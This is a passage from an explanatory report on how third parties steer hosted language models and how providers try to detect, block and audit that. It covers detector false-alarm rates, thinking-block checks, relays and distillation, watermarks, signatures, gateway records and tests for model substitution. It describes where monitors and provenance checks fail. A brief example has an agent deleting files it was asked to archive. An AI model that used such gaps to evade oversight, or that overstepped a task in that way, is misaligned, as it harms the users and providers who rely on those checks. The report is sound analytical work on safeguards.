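
A provider can't recognise steering itself. When the bank chooses one of 16 letters, the model writes all 16 normally, and its internal values contain no sign of the bank's later choice. In a test of separate keys for separate policies, using 20 invented entities, the monitor identified whose secret an answer had disclosed 80% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. That result doesn't help here, because every one of those disclosures happened inside the model.

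### Rare abuse and false alarms

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 use steering in a way that breaks its rules. Suppose also that its detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 100 | 95 |
| Other | 999,900 | 9,999 |
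| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are correct. At 15 minutes per flagged account, reviewing the whole list takes about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. None of the detectors above has been shown to come close to that rate on realistic traffic.

A second test can remove most of the false alarms. If it keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 86 true and 100 false alarms remain. This works only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. For example, both tests could wrongly flag a research group because it samples every question 16 times.

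A very low false-positive rate is also hard to prove. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%, a provider needs about 30,000 independent harmless cases without a false alarm. Adding more cases helps little if they aren't independent. Khilar points out that 960 test windows without a false alarm show only that the rate is below about 12%, because they were all drawn from the same 24 weeks.

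A false-alarm rate that is low per request can be high for a busy customer. If each harmless request has an independent 0.1% chance of raising an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is 5% for a customer who sends 50 requests and 63% for one who sends 1,000. *Let Them Steal* (2026), a paper on a trap for people who copy models, therefore reports false alarms for whole sessions. In 500 simulated harmless sessions of 50 medical questions each, the rate was 1.3% at one threshold and zero at a stricter one. A provider looking for steering should measure errors per account, because the busiest customers are the most likely to run evaluations and retries.

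The provider may also be unable to tell how well its detector works. *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) simulated an AI company's traffic, including several kinds of abuse, and trained a detector on it. The detector's score was the share of its alarms that were correct, averaged over all levels of detection, with 1 as a perfect score. It scored 0.993 against the true labels, which only a simulation can supply, but 0.313 against the incomplete and delayed labels that a safety team would have. The higher score is weak evidence about real traffic, because Lee wrote the rules that generated the data, but the gap suggests that past enforcement decisions can be a poor test of a detector. Steering would probably leave the labels even less complete, because few customers complain about a choice they never saw.

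### What the requests don't contain

The requests contain no sign of what the scorer rewards. The bank might choose the letter that best follows its style guide, the shortest letter or the one most likely to sell a loan. In each case the provider receives the same 16 requests and returns the same 16 letters.

The provider usually can't tell which letter the bank sent, either, unless a later request includes it. If the reader replies and the bank continues the conversation, the next request will normally contain the letter the reader saw. In piecewise selection, every new request starts with the pieces the program kept. With enough of these requests, a provider could compare the kept and discarded pieces and make a reasonable guess at what the scorer rewards. Researchers don't seem to have tried this.

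The purpose of steering is harder to establish. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) describes "probability placement", in which a seemingly neutral assistant secretly favours a sponsor's product without ruling out its competitors. A third party could do this with best-of-n selection if its scorer gave extra points for a brand name. Every candidate would still be a genuine answer from the hosted model, and the bias would lie only in which answers the third party showed to readers.

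Camargo also proves that output alone can't identify the source of such a bias. Suppose a model recommends brand A with probability 0.5, but readers see A recommended 80% of the time. An outside program could have added log(0.8/0.5) to the logit of A and log(0.2/0.5) to that of its only competitor, or someone could have trained a model to recommend A 80% of the time, with identical results. Camargo is writing about outside auditors, who see only what reaches the reader. A provider, by contrast, knows its own model but may never see the final text.

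When requests come through a relay, the provider can't even be sure who sent them. Khilar cites an example from Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), in which one relay forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day. If the traffic of such accounts matches that of ordinary users, a monitor that reads only the queries can't tell them apart.

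Providers can also use request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure as evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes how the company used both to attribute a campaign of over 13 million exchanges to the Chinese AI company MiniMax. Anthropic found the campaign while it was still active and checked its timing against MiniMax's public product plans. Such evidence can show who is behind a set of accounts, but not what they do with the answers.

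### Privacy and human review

A monitor that links requests has to keep a record of them. To enforce a limit on biased requests against someone with several accounts, the provider would have to pool all its customers' queries, which Carlini and colleagues describe as a significant privacy risk. For example, if the monitor refuses one customer's request because another customer sent something similar, the refusal reveals something about the other customer.

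Monitoring for steering might need less data than monitoring for harmful content. A provider could find repeated prompts and growing drafts by storing a keyed hash of the text, a short code that is always the same for the same text and that nobody can feasibly turn back into it. The hashes, output lengths and settings might be enough to find a token-by-token loop without keeping the bank's letters, but they wouldn't help a reviewer judge what the letters were for.

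Aremu and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could use a hidden detector to enforce policies that users would contest if they knew about them, and that monitoring without clear disclosure risks becoming opaque surveillance. A provider could instead disclose that it monitors for certain patterns and keep only the key or the exact thresholds secret.

Human review is the usual safeguard against false alarms. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, investigators examine suspicious activity to understand what the actor was doing, identify those responsible where the evidence allows, and ban the accounts involved. Khilar also recommends that an alarm prompt human review. In one of Khilar's tests, at least 94% of the accounts in a flagged group belonged to the campaign, but the group contained only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts, so a reviewer would still have to look for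 the rest.

A reviewer often can't resolve a case of suspected steering by reading the requests, because the requests and answers may all be harmless. The reviewer could ask the customer. The bank, for example, would probably explain that it picks the best of 16 letters and might even share its scorer, but the provider couldn't confirm from its own traffic that the bank actually used that scorer.

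## What can a provider block, and whom can it hold responsible?

A provider can act against steering without first recognising it. It can block a method for all customers, block answers based on their content, or restrict a particular customer. Each option misses some steering and affects some people who did nothing wrong.

| What the provider blocks | Example | Steering that continues | Others affected |
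|---|---|---|---|
| A method | The API rejects changes to earlier messages | Anything that uses another method | Developers who used the feature for ordinary work |
| Content | A classifier stops an answer about dangerous biology | Steering towards text that looks harmless | Customers whose harmless requests look dangerous |
| A customer | The provider bans an account | The same steering by anyone else | A platform's other customers, if they share its account |

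Providers have blocked steering methods by removing logprobs, sampling settings and prefill. Anthropic has also restricted changes to earlier parts of a conversation since it released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026.

### Editing an earlier message

When a Claude model reasons before it answers, the API returns the reasoning to the caller as an encrypted "thinking block". To continue the conversation, the caller sends the block back with all the earlier messages, so the model can use its previous reasoning. According to Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks that nothing before the block has changed. The check covers the earlier messages, the list of tools and the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions.

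Suppose the bank's program asks Claude Fable 5.2 for a letter and then for a shorter version. The conversation now contains two thinking blocks, one before each draft. The table shows how the rules in Anthropic's developer documentation apply to changes the program might make before its third request.

| Change | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a message at the end | Valid | Valid |
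| Changes the limit on answer length | Valid | Valid |
| Removes the first block | Removed | Valid |
| Rewords the request for a shorter version | Valid | Invalid |
| Corrects the customer's name in the first message | Invalid | Invalid |
| Updates the time in the system prompt | Invalid | Invalid |

If a block is invalid, the API by default rejects the whole request, and the bank gets no letter. Sending the same request again produces the same error. The bank can instead set the API to drop the first invalid block and every block after it. The model then receives both drafts, but not the dropped reasoning. Anthropic warns that this can greatly increase the number of output tokens, presumably because the model has to redo that reasoning. In a discounted batch, the API drops invalid blocks unless the caller asks for an error.

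The check applies to every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts opened on or after August 31, 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it finds that distillation-related abuse is most concentrated among them.

Distillation is also the main reason Anthropic gives for the check. A user could change what came before a thinking block to get Claude to reveal the encrypted reasoning, which could then help train another model. In the developer documentation, Anthropic adds that nobody should be able to replay reasoning from one set of instructions under another, possibly hostile, set. Anthropic doesn't mention decoding-time steering in either explanation.

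The check also breaks some ordinary programs. Many put the current time in the system prompt, summarise old messages to save space, or insert a reminder for one turn and delete it afterwards. Anthropic offers replacements for most of these edits, but developers have to rewrite working code to use them. A program can still replace an entire conversation with a summary, because that leaves no old thinking block to check.

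### Tying reasoning to an account or model

On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, a thinking block works only in the account that produced it or in a linked one. If any other account sends the block, the API drops it and answers without it. Anthropic automatically links accounts that belong to the same parent organisation.

Anthropic gives two reasons for this rule. Reasoning can contain private information, which a leaked transcript might otherwise expose. The rule also makes it harder for people banned for copying models to continue by reusing old transcripts from a new account.

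Anthropic also restricts which other models can use its newest models' reasoning. According to its release notes, the API drops Fable 5.2's thinking blocks when a conversation moves to a model such as Opus 5.5. A company that writes first drafts with an expensive model and corrects them with a cheaper one therefore loses the first model's reasoning when it switches.

OpenAI made a related change on November 17, 2026. According to its changelog, GPT-6.2 changes how the API preserves reasoning when a caller edits the beginning of a conversation, and how it handles the separate field for instructions. OpenAI doesn't explain in the entry why it made these changes, or whether an edited conversation produces an error, loses its reasoning or continues with it. It refers developers to a migration guide for details.

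### How these rules affect steering

Anthropic's rules hardly affect best-of-n selection. If the bank requests 16 versions of its next letter, all 16 follow the same conversation, so whichever version the bank keeps, the text before that version's thinking block is unchanged.

The bank can apparently also edit a finished letter if it does so before requesting the next one. If the program replaces "customers" with "clients" and always sends the edited letter from then on, the next thinking block will come after the edited version and match it. Changing the letter after the model has produced that block would invalidate the block.

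A small model that writes fresh advice for every turn has to send it as a new system message, since changing the system prompt would invalidate the earlier reasoning. Anthropic is testing a system message that stays in the model's context for only one turn. After that turn, the message has to remain in the conversation record, but it no longer uses any tokens.

Piecewise selection is harder if the program repeatedly replaces earlier drafts. The program can start a new conversation with the chosen pieces in the prompt, but then the model has to reason from the beginning each time. A check on earlier messages doesn't affect proxy-tuning or fixed biases, because they change the tokens within one answer. On these models, the lack of probabilities is the larger obstacle.

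Tying reasoning to an account mainly affects relays. A relay that sends successive turns of a conversation through unrelated accounts loses the reasoning each time it changes account. It still gets an answer, but the answer may take longer and use more tokens.

### Stopping harmful answers

Providers also use classifiers, programs that sort requests or answers by risk. According to OpenAI's guide to the safety checks introduced with GPT-5, if an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, the API returns an error and OpenAI sends a warning by e-mail. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model.

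OpenAI can also hold back an answer for more checks when a user may be breaking its policies. Normally an API can stream an answer, sending the text as the model writes it. With the delay, the reader sees the text only after the full check passes; otherwise, the request stops. This protects better than stopping an answer halfway, but it also delays any harmless answers that OpenAI holds back.

Anthropic can stop a request before the model writes anything or partway through the answer. Since September 24, 2026, it has charged for refusals that arrive before any output if they fall in the "bio", "frontier_llm" or "reasoning_extraction" category. Such refusals remain free in other categories. Anthropic reports "low volumes of false positives" in the three charged categories but gives no figures in its announcement.

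OpenAI's guide doesn't include detection or false-positive rates either, so customers can't judge the accuracy of the checks from these documents. The text classifiers that Aremu and colleagues tested and the single-context monitor that Brown and colleagues tested all missed at least a quarter of the attacks. Both tests used deliberately difficult attacks, though, and the providers' own systems may be considerably better.

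Best-of-n selection makes each false alarm less disruptive but produces more of them. If a classifier wrongly stops 1% of the bank's letters and the bank makes one request per customer, one customer in 100 gets no letter. With 16 requests per customer, the bank almost always has 15 or 16 letters left to choose from and may not notice the problem. But writing to 1,000 customers then takes 16,000 requests and causes about 160 false alarms. A provider that counts alarms per account could mistake a careful bank for a persistent offender.

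False alarms are also hard to contest without an explanation. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes receiving a warning while building what they say was ordinary business software. They appealed, but the reply didn't identify the prompt or the policy behind the warning. This single complaint doesn't establish that the warning was a mistake, or how common such mistakes are.

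### Harmless answers, misleading result

A check on each answer still works when a third party uses selection, and it even covers the answers that the third party discards.

Checking individual answers works less well when the harm comes from how someone combines them. Suppose a comparison website asks a hosted model for the advantages of one bank's loan and, in a separate request, for the drawbacks of a competitor's, then publishes the two answers side by side as a comparison. Both answers may be accurate and fairly written, but readers never learn about the first loan's drawbacks or the second loan's advantages. The provider can check each answer but doesn't see the page that combines them.

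Selection can have the same effect across many readers, as in the hidden product placement Camargo describes, because checking individual answers can't measure a pattern of choices.

Stateful monitoring can help when parts of a task appear in several requests and at least some of them look suspicious. It helps less when every part is harmless and the third party assembles the result on its own computer. A provider also cannot check later edits. If the hosted model correctly writes "you are not eligible for this loan" and the third party deletes "not", the provider's records contain only the original sentence.

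### Monitoring agents on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has a separate monitor for agents that use GPT-6 Astra to take actions such as transferring data or deleting files. It reviews the model's reasoning and actions to find cases where the agent may have misunderstood its instructions. It works asynchronously, so the agent continues during the review.

Suppose the bank asks an agent to archive 400 old letters, and the agent starts deleting the originals. If the monitor stops it after 40 deletions, that saves the other 360 letters but can't restore the first 40. OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* therefore advises developers to keep their own safeguards, including human approval for important actions. The API has no general way to resume a stopped conversation.

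The monitor can block later requests in a conversation if the developer uses one of several features in OpenAI's Responses API that preserve the conversation's context, because the system can then recognise that the requests belong together. Without these features, according to the guide, the monitor can only send an alert. An OpenAI help page says instead that there is no monitoring at all without them. According to both sources, the monitor doesn't cover Chat Completions, OpenAI's other text interface, although other safety checks apply there. This gap probably matters less than it seems, because Astra can call tools only through the Responses API.

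The monitor isn't designed to detect outside steering. OpenAI writes that a flag doesn't establish that the user broke a policy, or even that the agent disobeyed. If a third party's program had the model propose several actions and always chose the riskiest, the monitor might flag that action. But the model would have proposed the action itself, so the flag might not show that an outside program chose it.

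### Restricting one customer of a platform

Many companies use a model through a platform that holds the account with the provider. Suppose 2,000 businesses, including the bank, share one platform's account, and one of them breaks the rules. If the provider can't tell them apart, it has to tolerate the abuse, ask the platform to deal with it, or cut off all 2,000.

Anthropic introduced user profiles on October 20, 2026 to address this problem. The platform creates a profile for each customer and attaches its identifier to that customer's requests. Anthropic can then restrict or ban one profile without affecting the rest of the platform's account. Since October 21, the platform has been able to look up which of its profiles are restricted or banned. Anthropic is also testing automatic notices.

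A profile can represent an individual user of the platform's product or a company the platform resells access to. According to Anthropic's *List User Profiles*, it can include a name, a country, coded versions of the name and e-mail address, and the date the customer joined the platform. Anthropic doesn't verify these details, so the system depends on platforms being honest. It works well when a platform wants to keep one bad customer from disrupting the others, but less well when a relay wants to conceal its customers.

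A profile may also identify the wrong party when the platform does the steering. Suppose the platform secretly uses a scorer to select letters that recommend a sponsor's insurance, then sends them to the bank. The requests carry the bank's profile because the bank is the customer they serve, but the bank didn't choose the scorer. To identify who is responsible, Anthropic would need to know who selected the answers, and the profile doesn't record that.

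OpenAI's equivalent is the safety identifier, a stable code that a developer can send for each end user. OpenAI recommends the identifier but doesn't require it, and asks developers to hash e-mail addresses or internal names before sending them. If OpenAI finds a clear violation, it can block the associated identifier from its models.

Blocking an identifier has serious limits. OpenAI says it currently can't unblock one, so a mistake is hard to correct. A blocked person could also open a new account on the platform and get a new identifier, so OpenAI asks platforms to prevent this. If violations continue, the whole organisation can still lose access.

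Services that forward requests to several providers can pass such codes along. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* (2026) describes a setting that does this for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so that a provider can act against one user instead of all of a team's traffic. In its advice on safeguards, Anthropic lets developers choose whether to pass coded user IDs, which they can do without creating full profiles, and says the IDs help it locate violations more precisely.

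Bans are common, though most probably have nothing to do with steering. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, up from the 1.45 million Anthropic reported for the previous six months. Anthropic doesn't break down the totals by product or reason, so the increase could reflect more abuse, better detection or a surge in fake accounts. In some suspicious cases, Anthropic also asks for an identity document and a live selfie, as Business Today (2026) reported in April.

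### Verified access

A provider can check customers before giving them access to its most sensitive models. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has approved through programmes such as its Cyber Verification Program. It describes the model as having the same capabilities as Fable 5.2.

User profiles can also list such approvals as "trust grants", for example for cybersecurity work, with the status active, pending or rejected. The interface described in Anthropic's *User Profiles* also lets a platform create a link that a customer can use to enrol in a programme. A security company could therefore get its own approval while still using a platform's account.

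OpenAI has several restricted programmes. Daybreak, for people who defend computer systems, has two tiers, Blue and Red. Blue gives access to general-purpose models for work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Red requires separate approval and gives access to specially trained models that can test whether an attack works. GPT-6 Rosalind, a biology model, is available to approved organisations for internal research by authorised users.

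Verification reduces the number of unknown third parties who can steer a restricted model. It also gives the provider a known organisation to contact about suspicious requests. But it excludes legitimate users who lack the time, documents or status to qualify, such as independent researchers.

### Reselling, altering and selecting output

A provider can also forbid conduct in its customer contracts that it can't block technically. Anthropic says its Usage Policy and Terms of Service both prohibit illicit distillation, and that customers who break its rules may lose access.

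Reselling access is not always a violation. Anthropic's user profiles include a category for companies to which a platform resells access, so Anthropic clearly expects some platforms to resell. OpenAI's terms for Rosalind are narrower, since they limit customers to internal research, which excludes reselling. Whether a reseller is in violation therefore depends on whether its own agreement permits it to resell that particular model.

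A third party that alters a model's output by replacing "customers" with "clients", or by choosing the best of 16 generated letters, isn't training a new model, so a ban on distillation wouldn't normally apply. Secretly favouring a sponsor might break other rules, such as those against deceiving customers, but the provider would need evidence of how the third party chose the answers.

It is less clear whether a customer may train a scorer on the hosted model's answers. Anthropic describes distillation as extracting an advanced model's capabilities to train another model without authorisation. The scorer in BBox-Adapter learns to rate answers but can't write them, so it copies much less than a model trained to imitate the original. It is still another model trained on the hosted model's output, and whether a provider permits it depends on the exact wording of the contract. A bank could avoid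 the question by training its scorer only on letters written by its own staff.

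## How can anyone check afterwards whether output was steered?

A provider that forbids secretly favouring a sponsor can enforce the rule only if someone can establish what happened. Suppose one of the bank's customers complains about a letter that recommends a particular company's insurance. The bank gets its letters from a platform, which claims to use a Claude model. An auditor who investigates the complaint has four questions:

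1. Did a Claude model write the letter?
2. Did anyone change it after the model wrote it?
3. Did anyone choose it from several answers?
4. Does the platform use the particular model it advertises?

The answers are largely independent. For instance, the platform might charge the bank for an expensive Claude model but use a cheaper one, and the cheaper model could still have written every word of the letter.

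### Server logs

The most direct evidence is the provider's record of requests and answers. An investigator who finds the output there can compare the recorded version word by word with the one being checked, see which model wrote it, and look for other answers to the same prompt. But the provider may no longer have the record.

Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day retention of prompts and answers for its Mythos-class models, which now include versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. Best-of-n selection is also visible only across requests, although its purpose may be harmless.

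The rule mainly affects customers with zero data retention, a contract under which Anthropic doesn't store prompts or answers after responding. These customers have to turn on 30-day retention in a workspace before they can use the models there, though Anthropic has told some of them they may use Fable without it. The CX Today headline *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* is an overstatement, because when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, it still required retention unless it had expressly authorised an exception.

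The table follows Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

| Type of request | How long Anthropic keeps prompts and answers |
|---|---|
| Mythos-class models | 30 days |
| Other models, with a zero-retention contract | Not after the response |
| Discounted batches | 29 days, even with a zero-retention contract |
| Requests flagged by automated safety systems | Up to 2 years, under any contract |

The page is less clear about retention for other models when the customer has no zero-retention contract. It says Anthropic doesn't keep conversation content by default, but it also calls 30 days the "standard" setting for a workspace. On Amazon Bedrock and one of Google's platforms, the cloud company holds the records, so an auditor would have to ask that company for them.

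Thirty days gives a customer little time to receive a letter, become suspicious and persuade someone to investigate before the record disappears. By default, no Anthropic employee can read retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can do so in cases such as an automated safety alert, which a polite letter about insurance would be unlikely to set off. A tamper-proof log records each access.

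OpenAI has announced a different system, called Private Safety Processing. According to CX Today, it monitors requests without retaining customers' prompts and answers. This could catch misuse as it happens, but OpenAI would presumably have nothing to compare with a letter that turns up later.

### Text watermarks

A watermark lets an investigator test the text itself, without finding the original request. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the method uses the many points where several words would do equally well. At those points, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice, instead of the usual random number, so someone with the key can later check whether the choices match it. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

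In a simplified scheme, the program draws two candidate words at each position, at random according to the model's probabilities. It uses the key and the preceding words to compute a hidden score between 0 and 1 for every word in the vocabulary, then keeps the candidate with the higher score. Either candidate is equally likely to be kept, so over many letters "clients" is as common as before. But the chosen words have higher scores on average than chance would produce, and anyone with the key can calculate that average for a finished text.

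Text without the watermark has an average score of about 0.5. With the bank's probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the two candidates differ 49% of the time. When they differ, the winner's score averages two-thirds, which raises the overall average to 0.58. If the probabilities were similar at every position, a 400-word letter would score 5.6 standard deviations above ordinary text, which practically never happens by chance. A 25-word note would score only 1.4 above, and about one in 12 unmarked notes would score at least that high.

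Real text often leaves less choice about the next word. Anthropic gives the example of Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". Both candidates are then the same word, so the position adds nothing to the signal. The watermark is therefore weaker in factual text and code than in letters.

#### Which Claude models mark their text

Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with the EU AI Act and applies it worldwide. Models released since August 2, 2026 have it from launch, and the company is adding it to older ones. On November 3, Anthropic announced that text from Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 now carried the mark. It warned that text from Sonnet 4.6 might be unmarked if a request changed temperature, top_p or top_k from the default. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now also lists Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 under this warning.

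A bank that lowers the temperature on Sonnet 4.6 to make its letters more consistent could therefore accidentally lose the watermark. This doesn't happen on models that reject these settings.

The auditor could conclude little from a missing watermark, even with default settings. Someone might have rewritten the letter, or another company's model might have written it. A token-by-token loop could also weaken the mark, because an outside program chooses the words. If the auditor finds a watermark, it indicates only that Claude was probably involved at some point. Anthropic says the detector can't always distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. The mark also contains no information about the user, the organisation or the conversation.

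The customer who received the letter probably can't run the test, because Anthropic's detector is in private preview. It is available to groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and to some companies that have to check their own Claude output.

### Signed responses

A watermark may survive light editing, so it can't rule out that someone inserted the insurance recommendation. A digital signature, which the provider calculates from the text and a private key, can rule this out. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Changing a single character of the text makes it invalid, and nobody without the private key can produce a new one.

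*Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a signature scheme called sign-c for agents that reach a model through a relay. Because the relay decrypts messages to forward them, it can also alter them. In experiments on bug fixes for the web framework Django, changing one part of the model's output introduced a security flaw in 69% of attempts. In runs without tampering, a hidden security test failed 10.5% of the time.

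The provider signs a standardised version of the response that contains only the actions the model requested and the reason it stopped. Signing the entire response would cause false alarms, because honest relays reorder fields and change spacing. The signature also covers the request and its place in the conversation, so nobody can attach it to a different exchange. The customer's software is set up in advance to expect a signature, so it treats a missing one as a failure. In tests on widely used relay software, sign-c rejected every altered response and no legitimate ones, and it added 0.0167% to response time.

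This wouldn't yet help with the bank's letter, because sign-c leaves ordinary prose unsigned. Luo and colleagues note that the scheme can be extended to the body of a response. Someone would then have to define which changes to prose count as harmless reformatting. The signature would also become invalid if the bank itself replaced "customers" with "clients", so an invalid signature is evidence of a change but not of wrongdoing.

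### Records from the gateway

A relay that can send requests to several providers is also called a gateway. In *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, Wang and Tian (2026) propose a gateway that produces a record the customer can verify. Its sensitive part runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that even the computer's operator can't read. Before sending anything, the customer's software checks a cryptographic proof of which program is running there, a step called attestation.

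The customer then states which providers and models the gateway may use, and when, such as model B only if model A times out. The protected program enforces this rule and signs a record of every attempt, the reported token use, the expected charge and a hash of the complete answer. If the gateway calls model B without trying model A first, the customer's software rejects the result, even though B is a permitted model.

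A prototype completed 30 live requests, and in a separate speed test the protection added about 0.4 milliseconds. These tests were small, but they suggest speed wouldn't be the main obstacle.

In this design, the first successful answer ends the request, so the gateway can't collect several answers and choose one. A platform that uses the gateway can still send 16 separate requests and get 16 valid records. Wang and Tian state that their protocol doesn't guarantee a complete log, so the platform could show an auditor one record and omit the rest. The record also can't establish which model the provider ran, since the gateway receives only the model's name.

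*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes a simpler relay that forwards every request and response unchanged. It points out that if the protected program rewrites text, attestation proves only that the program ran, and the customer still doesn't know what the provider returned. *VeriRouter* (2026) covers the earlier choice of model and lets routers prove that they followed rules they had committed to in advance. Without that proof, a router could send a medical question to a cheap model while claiming to use a specialist one.

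### What 20 relays delivered

Ordinary relays provide neither provider signatures nor attested records, so their customers can only examine the responses they receive. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that sell access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price, and ten charged the same or more. The researchers chose relays that individuals in the United States could easily join and pay for, so the sample doesn't represent the whole market.

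For each model, they selected 25 questions that the official version usually answered correctly and at least two of three cheaper models usually got wrong. They asked each question five times through the relay and five times through the official API, then compared the scores.

In the first round, seven of the ten cheaper relays and two of the other ten differed noticeably from the official service. If price made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time, so this is at best weak evidence of a link with price. One relay answered only 41% of the Opus 5 questions correctly, while the official API answered all of them correctly.

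The researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model. Nine differed from the official service both times, five only the first time, two only the second time and 19 not at all. One relay that charged the official price did well on Astra questions in the first round but fell 25 points behind in the second. Asked the same question about a recent Super Bowl several times, it sometimes answered correctly and sometimes answered that the game had not yet taken place. The relay may have sent part of its traffic to an older model.

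The researchers also found other discrepancies:

- Four relays returned requests to use a tool although the customer had switched tools off. This happened only in the first round.
- Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for the same request. One of them charged for the extra tokens, and the researchers couldn't check the other four.
- None of 3,332 responses about code and software installation contained a confirmed malicious addition. An earlier study of 428 relays, cited by Luo and colleagues, did find nine that inserted code, but it tested different services and situations.

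A relay can pass the accuracy test and still replace some answers. The researchers simulated this by mixing official Astra answers with answers from cheaper models. The table shows how often the test detected the replacements.

| Share of answers replaced | Replaced by Claude Haiku 4.5 | Replaced by GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 0% |
| 25% | 100% | 4% |
| 50% | 100% | 78% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

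Even these figures may be optimistic, because the researchers had used the same cheaper models to select the questions.

### Testing which model a service runs

Comparing accuracy is a crude test, since two models can be equally accurate and still write differently. Comparing the probabilities of their outputs is more sensitive. Gao, Liang and Guestrin did this in *Model Equality Testing* (2025) and found differences between commercial hosts of the same Llama models. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues evaluated tests based on text and on log probabilities under the random variation of real services, and argued for hardware-backed verification.

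In *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) compared seven services that offered DeepSeek models against DeepSeek's own API. They collected 600 one-token answers from each service by repeating 12 prompts. They estimated each answer's probability from the counts and calculated the KL divergence from the official model's probabilities. They then subtracted the divergence that chance alone would produce and averaged the results.

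DeepSeek's API scored almost exactly zero when tested against itself. The six outside services scored between 0.12 and 0.57, all far beyond what chance would explain. The researchers work at Tencent, which competes with some of these services, but they have published their code so others can repeat the test.

A second measurement was used to find services that behave abnormally only occasionally. Each service generated 20 texts of 500 tokens, and the official model was used to score how unexpected each text was compared with what that model would normally write. StreamLake had the smallest typical deviation of the seven services but the second-largest extreme deviation, which an average could have hidden.

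The test needs log probabilities only from the official model, so it works on services that return only text. But its second part needs an official API that both returns log probabilities and continues a draft, and many current Claude and GPT models don't offer both. For those models, a tester has to compare text with text, as in the relay study. A dishonest service could also recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

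#### Why steering looks like substitution

These tests can show that a service behaves differently from the official model, but not why. Wu, Ying and colleagues list older versions, lower numerical precision and different software settings among the possible causes. Steering by an intermediary could also cause the difference.

Suppose a relay uses the genuine model but adds a logit bias of 1.0 to "clients", as the bank did in the first example. The KL divergence between the new probabilities and the original ones is

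0.47 × log(0.47/0.67) + 0.47 × log(0.47/0.24) + 0.06 × log(0.06/0.09) ≈ 0.12

This is about the same as the lowest score among the six third-party DeepSeek services. Each service's score was an average over 12 prompts, and a bias on one word would affect few of those prompts. Proxy-tuning changes many words, so it could produce a similar average even if the genuine large model still supplied most of the prediction.

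Selection can have the same effect. If the relay requests two answers and returns one containing "clients" whenever it can, the word's share rises from 24% to 42%, though every answer still comes unaltered from the advertised model. A relay that selects for correctness may score higher than the official API. The accuracy test used by Wu, Zhao and colleagues can detect whether a relay scores higher or lower than the official API.

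A changed prompt can also look like a different model. In an early trial for the relay study, Opus answered 6 of 40 questions correctly when the prompt included an explicit instruction about refusals, and 20 of 40 after the researchers removed that instruction. One relay that did poorly in both rounds presented the model as a coding assistant and reported about 59,500 extra input tokens per request. A long hidden prompt could explain both the extra tokens and the lower score, but the researchers couldn't confirm that one existed.

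Luo and colleagues had a relay alter a response and then ask the same model to polish it. A test for model substitution reported a difference in 54% of these runs, although the customer's chosen model had done the polishing. The test missed the tampering in the other 46%.

An auditor who finds a difference should therefore ask the service for its prompts, settings and selection rules before accusing it of using another model. The price may also help explain the difference. A relay that sells access below the official price has little reason to pay for 16 answers and discard 15, so it is more likely to be using another model or a cheaper configuration than best-of-n selection.

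### One letter out of 16

Suppose the platform in the insurance letter example used Claude Fable 5.2 as advertised and requested 16 letters with the same prompt. Its scorer picked one that recommended the sponsor, and the platform sent it unchanged. Suppose also that Anthropic signs the full text of every answer, which would require an extension of sign-c but would give the auditor the best possible evidence.

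| Evidence | What the auditor finds | Why it doesn't settle the question of selection |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Claude was probably involved | All 16 letters have the watermark |
| Provider's signature | Nobody changed the letter | All 16 letters have valid signatures |
| Gateway record | One request produced one answer | The other 15 requests have their own records |
| Test for model substitution | Perhaps a difference from the official model | A changed prompt could also cause it |
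| Anthropic's logs | The published letter and 15 other answers to the same prompt | The platform may have picked one at random |

The logs are the only evidence in the table that includes the discarded letters, and Anthropic can identify the published letter only if someone supplies its text. If the platform used a different model under a zero-retention contract, or if the complaint arrived after 30 days, comparing the published letter with the discarded ones may be impossible.

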